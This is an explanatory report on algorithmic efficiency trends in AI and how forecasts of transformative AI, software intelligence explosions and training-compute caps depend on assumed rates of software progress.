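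### How much remains to be found after a breakthrough?

Byrnes connects the question to an older debate about machine learning. On one view, which he loosely associates with Paul Christiano, people who attempt something new quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. In 2018 Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software tools and data of 2017, could nearly match the methods of 2017 within three years, or 60 person-years of work. On the other view, a great many improvements remain to be found. Together they would save orders of magnitude of compute, but discovering them would take many thousands of person-years.

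If the first view is right, the compute needed should fall quickly just after a breakthrough and then level off, and most of the long-run gain would have to come from new approaches. If the second is right, the compute needed should keep falling for years. On ImageNet, progress slowed somewhat but did not level off. The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 4.3-fold in the first two years, halving every 11 months, and about tenfold in the next five, halving every 18 months.

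The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, shows a similar pattern. According to a commenter on Byrnes's post, each doubling in the number of records cut training time by about 43% at first, and by about 31% after roughly the twelfth record. Contestants had found the easiest improvements by then, but they kept finding others. The contest measures time on fixed hardware, so it also rewards code that merely makes better use of the chips.

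Byrnes leans towards the first view and cites the history of language models as weak evidence for it. Another commenter objected that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, used many techniques that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, including an optimiser called Muon that may roughly halve the compute needed by itself. Forty techniques that each cut compute by 5% would together cut it nearly 8-fold if their savings did not overlap. Overlap would reduce that figure, as it did for the Transformer refinements. One of the researchers replied that the newer techniques were outside the period they had studied.

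Some of the disagreement comes from an exception in Byrnes's version of the first view, which allows that a new paradigm may be hard to discover. Christiano's claim about the graduate students has no such exception. Someone who accepts the exception can defend the view by calling almost any large later gain a new paradigm. For example, ImageNet's later gains came partly from new architectures, and it's unclear whether GoogLeNet improved on AlexNet's approach or took a different one.

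## How do AI forecasts turn past gains into a rate of software progress?

Forecasts of future AI capabilities usually compare the compute developers will be able to afford with the compute a capability requires. Better algorithms lower that requirement, so forecasters have to assume how fast it falls each year. They usually take this rate from efficiency gains on capabilities that some system has already reached, then apply it to a capability that no system has reached.

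### The effective-compute model

Suppose the largest training run today uses *C*₀ FLOP, physical compute grows by a factor *c* each year, and algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year. Effective compute after *t* years is

$$E(t) = C_0\,(c\,a)^t$$

The capability arrives when *E*(*t*) reaches *R*, the compute that today's algorithms would need for it:

$$t = \frac{\ln(R/C_0)}{\ln(c\,a)}$$

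A forecaster gets the same date by leaving physical compute unadjusted and letting the requirement fall to *R*/*a*^*t*. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* compares adjusted compute with a requirement derived from scaling laws. Users choose how investment, hardware prices and algorithms will develop. Because these inputs are uncertain, the model gives a probability for each year.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the best-known forecast of this kind, says there were about twelve orders of magnitude left to cover in 2020. The table shows how long that takes if physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the essay's figure from Epoch AI.

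| Yearly efficiency growth *a* | Years to arrival | Implied capability gain over the starting methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 18 | 110x |
| 3x | 12 | 350,000x |
| 10x | 8 | 50 million x |

These dates are only illustrations, since spending can't grow this fast indefinitely, but they show how much the arrival date depends on *a*. At the middle rate, a tenfold error in *R* shifts the arrival by about one year, while lowering *a* from 3 to 1.3 delays it by six years.

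The last column shows where the distinction between capability gains and efficiency gains enters the model. *R* is the compute the older methods would have needed to reach the capability, and the first successful run uses *R*/*a*^*t*, so the capability gain over the starting methods is *a*^*t*. The model assumes that this gain grows at the same steady rate as the efficiency gains used to set *a*. If Hernandez and Brown are right that efficiency often improves faster before a first success, this assumption makes the forecast too late. The model also fails if the older methods could never reach the capability, because *R* is then infinite.

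### Cotra's biological anchors

The forecast that Astral Codex Ten reviews is Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* (2020), written when she was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates when developers could afford to train a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based her estimates of *R* on biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she said these estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude.

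Cotra considered both steady, incremental algorithmic progress and a "breakthrough" that takes the difficulty of training such a model from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible". Such a breakthrough is a capability gain, and her wording is close to OpenAI's description of breakthroughs in its post about Hernandez and Brown's paper.

Her main source for the incremental rate was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time on ImageNet. She also used Paul Christiano's reading of Grace's survey, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened these times for two reasons. First, large groups of researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but progress towards a model that nobody has trained has to come through proxies such as image classifiers. Second, training such a model might require solving several partly separate problems, such as vision,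 language and motor control.

Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that Cotra lowered her rate partly because benchmark gains may not carry over to other uses. Her text largely supports him, though her argument is more specific. She thought the 44-fold figure would overstate progress towards a capability that hadn't yet appeared, whereas Hernandez and Brown thought it left out the faster progress before a capability appears.

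Cotra gave each biological comparison its own halving time and a limit on the total improvement after 2020:

| Basis for the requirement | Halving time | Yearly fall | Limit on total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's computation up to adulthood | 3.5 years | 1.22x | 100x |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 3 years | 1.26x | 100x |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 years | 1.26x | 1,000x |
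| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 2 years | 1.41x | 1,000x |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 2 years | 1.41x | 10,000x |
| Computation over the whole of evolution | 2 years | 1.41x | 100,000x |

"Short" and "long" refer to how much a model must do before its trainers can tell whether it did well. Cotra set higher limits on improvement where the requirement was larger, which partly reflects the idea that better methods save more on harder problems. But the limits are low by later standards. At an improvement of 3x a year, developers would reach a 100-fold limit in just over four years. A single gain of the size Hernandez and Brown guessed for Go would be enough to reach the limit for medium tasks.

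These halving times and limits describe a gradual decline, with no sudden drop for a breakthrough. But according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra thought her model underestimated the chance of transformative AI in the long run, because researchers would probably find approaches other than scaling up 2020 methods.

She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and she called the estimates "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, her announcement of the report. A reviewer there summarized the fall in the requirement as about one order of magnitude per decade, or 1.26x a year, and worried that the actual fall would be faster.

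Astral Codex Ten shares that concern. It compares Cotra's rate of about 30% a year with Epoch AI's later estimate of 200%, or 3x, and attributes the gap mainly to ImageNet, where AlexNet's accuracy was an easy threshold. On a logarithmic scale, the ImageNet result accounts for only about two thirds of the gap. The other third comes from Cotra's downward adjustment of Hernandez and Brown's rate, which was 1.7x a year.

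The 3x estimate is also for capabilities that models had already reached. It's good evidence that Cotra's rate was too low for language models, but it doesn't measure how much compute new methods have saved on the way to transformative AI.

### Davidson's takeoff model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Its measure of progress is again effective compute. Tom Davidson also led the study that introduced compute-equivalent gain.

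In his model, the rate of software progress can change. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out separate production functions (formulas for how inputs combine to produce an output) for goods and services, hardware research and software research. More research effort therefore brings faster software progress, which matters most once AI does some of the research.

The model still needs a starting rate, which Astral Codex Ten puts at about 30% a year for Davidson, the same as Cotra's, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Anson Ho says that Davidson also made a similar argument about benchmarks, and the low rate is consistent with that. Production functions of this type are smooth, so a little more research gives a little more efficiency. They can produce very fast progress, but modeling a sudden 1,000-fold gain at one threshold would require a separate term.

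The low rate had a large effect on the forecast. Davidson's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into the model in 2025, the date moved to 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten. Those figures raised the growth of physical compute as well as software.

### Rates in newer forecasts

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* assumes that effective compute grows about 15x a year. If physical compute grows 3.6x to 4.1x a year, software contributes about 4x. That is slightly above the 3x from the 2024 study of language models, but well below Anson Ho's guess of 10x for existing capabilities. The 4x and 10x figures can both be right, since catching up to existing capabilities can be faster than progress at the frontier.

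The essay also converts effective compute into capability. GPT-4 used an estimated 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored about one standard deviation higher on exams designed for people. From this and similar comparisons, Redwood Research estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds slightly more than one standard deviation of human ability in a profession, and it extrapolates this relationship beyond the best humans. The extrapolation has the same weakness as the efficiency factor, because all the evidence comes from capability levels that models had already reached.

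The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, guesses that AI would start to improve itself seriously once it could do tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months, according to Astral Codex Ten. This threshold is a length of task instead of an amount of compute. Forecasters who extend the trend in task length directly don't need a separate software rate as long as past conditions continue. But that trend combines the effects of compute growth, steady software improvements and any past jumps, so they can't tell how it would change if one of these stopped.

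Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet and changing each parameter to his own estimate. His median came out at around 2030, about twenty years before hers. A critic asked why he didn't admit that his intuition came before the parameters. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that intuition still played a central role. The model's structure does little to narrow the forecast when the evidence allows such different rates.

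### Two histories with the same total

In one hypothetical decade of software progress, efficiency improves threefold every year. In another, it improves 1.5-fold a year, and one new method improves it another 1,000-fold.

| | Steady progress | Slow progress and one jump |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year total | 3^10 ≈ 59,000x | 1.5^10 × 1,000 ≈ 58,000x |
| Next two years without a jump | 9x | 2.25x |
| Next two years with another jump | (no jumps) | 2,250x |

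Researchers could easily tell these histories apart if they had good yearly measurements of the old and new methods at the same difficult threshold, but they rarely do. Suppose the jump came in the fifth year and made a new capability possible. Researchers who track that capability from its first success will find that the compute it needs falls by 1.5x a year, because the jump happened before their data begin. Researchers who compare the first and last methods of the decade will find a total fall of 59,000x or 58,000x, depending on the history, and both average about 3x a year. A statistical fit that assumes constant yearly improvement will also spread the jump over the whole decade.

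The jump might also not appear at an older, easier threshold if the new method saves much less compute there, as seems to have been the case with the Transformer. Developers also adopt a new method at different times, which makes a sudden jump look gradual.

If jumps come at random, once a decade on average, the average two-year gain on a logarithmic scale is

$$1.5^2 \times 1{,}000^{0.2} \approx 9$$

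This is the same as the steady forecast. But in that world, the two-year gain has an 82% chance of being 2.25x and an 18% chance of being at least 2,250x, so it would never be near 9x. A steady forecast can therefore be right on average over many decades but badly wrong about the next two years.

Growth in physical compute narrows the gap between the dates. Suppose a capability needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year. The capability would arrive after 3.9 years with steady progress, or after 5.5 years with slow progress and no jump. If a jump came early enough, the capability could arrive after 1.4 years. At Redwood Research's rate of 15x a year, a 1,000-fold jump equals about two and a half years of ordinary progress.

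### Three ways to change the model

A forecast could use separate rates for new and existing capabilities, following the distinction in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The frontier rate would determine when the first developer reaches a capability, and the catch-up rate would determine how soon many developers could afford it. If the catch-up rate is 10x and distillation and copying account for half of it on a logarithmic scale, the frontier rate is only about 3.2x.

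Public data can give a rough catch-up rate, but nobody has measured the frontier rate. To estimate it properly, a laboratory would have to train a model with last year's methods at this year's scale, which would cost as much as training a new model and produce a worse one. Extrapolating from smaller runs would be cheaper but less reliable.

A second option is to add jumps to the steady rate:

$$\ln A(t) = g\,t + \sum_i \ln J_i$$

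Here *A*(*t*) is the efficiency factor, *g* the steady rate and each *J* the size of one jump. The modeller has to estimate how often jumps come and how large they are. A single jump in ten years is weak evidence about either. If jumps come at random, the 95% interval for their long-run frequency runs from about one every 400 years to one every 1.8 years. The chance of another within two years could then be anywhere from 0.5% to 67%.

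Including smaller improvements would provide more data, but Amodei's figures for their typical sizes don't include how often each size occurs. The leading companies may have recorded this, though they have little reason to publish it.

Forecasts can also count jumps twice. If a steady rate of 3x a year already includes the gain from the Transformer, a modeller needs to lower that rate before adding a separate chance of future breakthroughs.

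The third option lets the efficiency factor depend on physical compute as well as time:

$$A(t, C) = a^t \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^s$$

If *s* is zero, this is the standard model. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, an LSTM needs 24-fold more compute to match the gain a Transformer gets from tenfold more, which makes *s* about 0.38. If compute grew 3.6x a year, measured efficiency relative to LSTMs would then grow 1.6x a year with no new inventions. A forecaster using the standard model would treat this as a rate of invention and expect it to continue even if compute stopped growing.

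Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 8 months, or about every 13 months when compute is held at 10^18 FLOP. Correcting for scale in this way lowers the yearly gain from 2.8x to 1.9x. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers, so a modeller who makes this correction still has to decide whether to expect another change of that kind.

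This option needs training runs of both old and new methods at many sizes, and *s* has to stay the same beyond the sizes tested. It also makes the causes of past progress harder to identify. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* estimates that training a GPT-3-level model now takes 170 times less compute. But the paper warns against treating efficiency's share of effective compute as a separate cause, because developers might not have achieved those savings without more compute.

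### Too early or too late?

Researchers have optimised for the benchmarks used to measure progress, which can lead forecasters to predict AGI too early. Cotra's adjustments guard against this. The concern is still partly valid, particularly for rates taken from recent benchmark scores. If much of a 10x rate reflects skills that are easy to test, a forecaster who applies it to all human work will expect AGI too soon.

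Other critics worried that the forecast's predicted date was too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a new paradigm would make Cotra's calculation obsolete, and that nobody could express such a change as a multiplier on compute. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such paradigm had appeared by 2026, and that progress had mostly stayed smooth and measurable. It identifies one recent break in trend, the arrival of reasoning models around 2024, but considers it too small to count.

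Six years without a 1,000-fold jump is only weak evidence against such jumps. If they come once a decade on average, there is a 55% chance of seeing none in six years. The six years are stronger evidence against a jump every year or two.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra's model as overconfident because it used a single fixed value for algorithmic efficiency. He wanted a distribution that changes over time. Using a wide range for *a* would be an easy improvement, since it needs no new data, but a range of steady rates still doesn't allow for a jump. If *a* could be anything from 1.5 to 10, the model would allow a gain of 2.25x to 100x over the next two years, but would still exclude a gain of 2,250x.

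The choice of model matters most for early dates. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says that most scenarios with fully automated AI research before 2028 now require a fairly large breakthrough that departs from the trend. A smooth model would give those scenarios very little probability unless its steady rate of progress were very high.

Early dates also mattered most to Open Philanthropy. Cotra told Filan that its decisions depended on whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within 10 to 20 years. If it was, the organisation could fund specific work with the companies and types of model likely to be involved. If it was at least 30 years away, slower projects such as broad education would look better. A forecast that leaves out jumps could lead a funder to choose projects that produce results too late. If the forecast overestimates jumps,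 the funder could commit money to companies and methods that no longer matter when the capability arrives.

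## What follows if research speeds up but training compute does not grow?

Forecasts of steady software progress assume that people keep doing the research. If AI systems took over that work, better software would also mean better researchers, and progress might speed up even on the same chips. That depends on how much past progress came from research and how much from using the same methods in larger training runs.

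### The software intelligence explosion

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider AI systems that can do all of AI development, from choosing research questions to running the experiments. The software improvements these systems found would make them more capable, or let more copies run on the same chips, so they would do the next round of research faster. If this loop keeps accelerating without much new hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

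Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) places the start of the explosion at the point when a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. At that point, the two together might achieve perhaps ten times as much as the humans alone, because they have different strengths.

The usual model relates the efficiency of AI software, *A*, to all the research effort that has gone into it so far, *R*:

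$$A = k\,R^{\,r}$$

Here *k* is a constant and *r* is the returns to software research. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*, so efficiency doubles if *r* is 1 and quadruples if *r* is 2.

The threshold for an explosion is *r* = 1. Suppose AI systems do all the research and their output is proportional to *A*. Each doubling of *R* takes twice as much work as the one before, but the AI systems are 2^*r* times as productive, so the doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long. Successive doublings therefore get shorter if *r* is above 1, but if it is below 1 they get longer and growth slows.

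The table shows what this model implies if the first twofold gain in efficiency takes six months:

| *r* | Length of each twofold gain relative to the last | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

This very simple model treats efficiency as one number, although training a better model and running more copies of an existing one depend on different improvements. It sets no upper limit on efficiency and assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell questions the last assumption. He argues that the difficulty of dividing up the work and recombining the results may hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

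*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models both the limits of software and the diminishing returns to parallel work. Davidson and Houlden guess that an explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, with about a 20% chance of more than ten years. Progress here is measured in years at the recent overall rate, which includes gains from more compute.

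### From a past rate to a value of *r*

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast efficiency grew with how fast cumulative research effort grew:

$$r = \frac{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor of efficiency})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor of research effort})}$$

If research effort grew 2.5-fold a year (an invented figure) and efficiency grew threefold, *r* would be 1.2. Published estimates of *r* lie on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain. They are also not independent, since Eth and Davidson's paper and Davidson and Houlden's paper both draw heavily on a 2024 study by Besiroglu and others.

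According to Anson Ho's essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Eth and Davidson pointed out that these estimates assume a conservative 3x a year for software progress. Ho now thinks the rate is closer to 10x and writes that the change should raise *r* "several-fold". But *r* depends on the logarithm of the rate, so if research effort grew as before, the correction is smaller:

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1$$

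In the example, *r* would rise from 1.2 to 2.5. Tripling *r* would take a rate of 27x a year. Ho's range of 2x to 50x implies anywhere from a 37% cut in *r* to a 3.6-fold increase. He notes that progress may have sped up recently with the growth of post-training. If that happened because companies put more effort into research, *r* may not have changed much.

The 10x figure is also a rate of catch-up progress, whereas an explosion requires progress at the frontier. If distillation and copying account for half of the 10x on a logarithmic scale, about 3.2x remains. In the example, *r* would then be 1.27, and the correction would almost disappear.

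Capability gains could also make the estimate of *r* too low. In the earlier history of slow progress and one 1,000-fold jump, efficiency grew about 3x a year on average, but researchers who started measuring after the first success found only 1.5x. From that rate they would estimate *r* at 0.44 instead of 1.2 and wrongly conclude that an explosion was impossible. Even with *r* at 1.2, a smooth formula would predict progress poorly, since an explosion might run for a long time before it produced the next jump.

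### Crediting research with what compute did

Some of the efficiency growth in these calculations may have come from using the Transformer in ever larger training runs rather than from research. Ho says existing models of the explosion include research effort, and sometimes the compute used for experiments, as sources of software progress, but none he knows of includes larger training runs. If some of the growth did come from larger runs, these models would overestimate *r*.

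Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a rough size for this error. It compares Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for models that grew along the historical path with what the same innovations would have saved at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The yearly gains follow from the totals:

| 2017 to 2025 | Compute grew as it did | Compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Total efficiency gain | 21,400x | 155x |
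| Doubling time | about 7 months | about 13 months |
| Gain per year | 3.5x | 1.9x |

Without the switch to Transformers, Forethought notes, the doubling time at fixed compute would be vastly longer.

The totals come from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Extending the revised curves to 2025 gives a total of roughly 8,000-fold, and about 170-fold at 10^18 FLOP. Progress at fixed compute would then be 57% as fast as measured progress, compared with 51% on the original figures. The length of the period doesn't affect this ratio, because a longer period slows both rates equally. Ho, for example, quotes 2.23x a year for nearly the same total, which implies about twelve years of progress instead of eight.

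If progress at fixed compute is half as fast, *r* is half as large. The September essay from Forethought calls this a compute bottleneck that could "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. An explosion would then require an original estimate of *r* above 2. If the assumed rate should also rise from 3x to 10x, which multiplies *r* by 2.1, the two corrections almost cancel, since 2.1 times 0.5 is about 1. But they can't simply be multiplied, because the 10x rate includes gains from data and post-training, and nobody has measured how much those gains depend on scale.

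Halving *r* probably overcorrects for the Transformer and similar innovations, because an explosion would begin with compute fixed at the level of the largest training runs at the time. Today's largest runs already exceed 10^18 FLOP by a factor of more than 100 million. Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data saves almost nothing at 10^18 FLOP, but it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

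A better correction might measure each innovation's savings at the compute developers were using when they adopted it, because an equally good invention would save that much during an explosion. At typical 2017 budgets, the Transformer saved about 77-fold. Multiplying this by 3.7 for Chinchilla's rule and by 2 for mixture-of-experts models gives about 570-fold, compared with the reconstructed 3,360-fold for 2023. The logarithm of 570 is 78% of the logarithm of 3,360, so *r* would fall by about a fifth. All of these corrections depend on extrapolating the LSTM curve far beyond the range anyone has tested.

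However, this calculation assumes that researchers would have found the same innovations without the growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that, arguing that limits on compute would make scale-dependent innovations harder to discover as well as less valuable.

### Could software progress continue without larger runs?

Better data is the most obvious way around the bottleneck. Ho suggests that AI systems might start an explosion just by building better reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring). *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides some evidence for gains from better data. In its grid experiment, whose largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, better data alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

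Some gains from data may need scale. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because ordinary language models had become good enough to earn some reward on the practice tasks. Ho also cites work by Khatri and others in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve, so their advantage grew with compute.

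Data would also become harder to improve once AI systems surpassed people. Companies now filter human text, pay experts for demonstrations, and build practice tasks from software that people have written. None of this can supply examples of research better than any human has done. AI systems would have to create such examples themselves, perhaps by thinking for much longer about each one, which would use scarce compute. Their training data would also contain less about techniques they had just invented than about the Transformer, which people have explained in millions of posts and tutorials.

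Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion without stopping it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. In the model, the effect depends on the type of slowdown. With *r* = 2, a 1,000-fold gain takes 1.7 years. If every step took 50% longer, the gain would take 2.5 years, and each step would still be shorter than the one before. If *r* fell to 1 instead, the gain would take 5 years with no acceleration. Forethought's conclusion therefore requires the slowdown to be the same at every step. If good data became steadily harder to create as AI systems improved, *r* would fall.

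There may also be large gains at fixed compute that nobody has found yet. They could come from one method with a much steeper curve or from many small improvements that work at any scale. Ho thinks both are probably hard to find, because otherwise researchers would have found them already. The lack of such discoveries is reasonable evidence about what thousands of people can find in a decade, but weaker evidence about what far more AI researchers could find. People also need far less data than language models to learn a new skill, which suggests that much better methods exist.

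More compute may also let researchers find new algorithms. According to Forethought's August essay, each level of compute makes available algorithms that were useless or too hard to notice at smaller scales. Researchers find these gradually, and an algorithm worth 3x today might be worth 100x in a larger run a few years later. If an explosion began when the largest runs used 10^32 FLOP, researchers might find many algorithms that were unavailable at 10^27.

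On this view, scale dependence means that past progress at fixed compute was slower than it looked, which makes an explosion less likely. But it also makes past progress a worse guide to the future, because the next pool of improvements might be much richer or poorer than the last. Forethought therefore considers the overall effect ambiguous. It leans towards expecting more room for improvement at larger scales, partly because the human brain is mostly a scaled-up primate brain yet can do many things no other primate can. That comparison is suggestive at best, since it doesn't show how many better training algorithms exist.

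If the pools exist, the timing of automation would matter a great deal. No new pool opens during an explosion at fixed compute, so AI researchers can make only the discoveries that people have left in the pools already open. They might find many if automation comes soon after a large increase in compute, but after years at the same scale, people may already have made the best ones.

Ho gives more weight to the bottleneck. After reviewing the evidence, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before, though still possible. He thinks automating research would definitely speed up progress, but sees only about a 15% chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year, which would normally take five years at his estimated rate of 10x a year. He calls the empirical evidence for the bottleneck shaky, and he and Parker Whitfill have argued that the debate needs experiments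 more than further modelling. For example, he suggests limiting researchers' compute to see how much their software progress slows.

### Would a cap on training compute hold?

Some proposals to prevent dangerous AI would limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap each run at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal's supporters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of three each year, which would gradually undermine the cap, so they also want to ban some AI research.

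Suppose a dangerous capability would need 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. Software then has to improve 1,000-fold before anyone can reach it under the cap:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| 10x | 3 years |
| 3x | 6.3 years |
| 1.9x (Forethought's fixed-compute estimate) | 10.8 years |

If much of the threefold rate came from growing training runs, a cap would remove that part, so the cap would hold for longer and banning research would be less necessary. But if some system has already reached the capability, developers may be able to distil that system into a smaller model, and the cap could fail sooner than the slowest rate suggests.

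Forethought is less optimistic about the reverse policy, which slows algorithmic progress while letting training compute grow. A plan called AI 2040 would do this, with the largest runs growing from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. Larger runs would make it easier to notice methods that scale more steeply. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a well-built one, and researchers would be unlikely to miss that.

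A cap on training runs could still leave researchers with plenty of compute for smaller experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in training two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for the experiments in the original papers. About half of the innovations would have been possible even if a cap had limited researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

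Limiting computing operations would block different work than limiting hardware. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without training a whole model. But some of those nine needed many chips at once. Developing one method for spreading training across chips used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s, so a cap on hardware could have stopped that work, but a cap on operations would not have.

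A cap of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed 18 of the 36 innovations, but none of the eight from 2024, seven of which used more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this trend continues, the median innovation will use 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow progress noticeably.

Counting innovations also gives a minor refinement the same weight as the Transformer. The Transformer's original experiments used only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so researchers could have discovered it under a strict cap. The experiments behind Chinchilla's rule used about 10^23 FLOP, over 2,000 times as much. But missing that rule would have mattered little under the same cap, since it reduces the compute needed by only about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP.

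Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to check that an innovation still helps in large models. That checking matters most for scale-dependent methods, so a cap could hinder them more than the catalogue suggests. But researchers under a cap would probably use less compute by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. They would also have more reason to look for methods that work well in small models, which are the ones most likely to undermine the cap.
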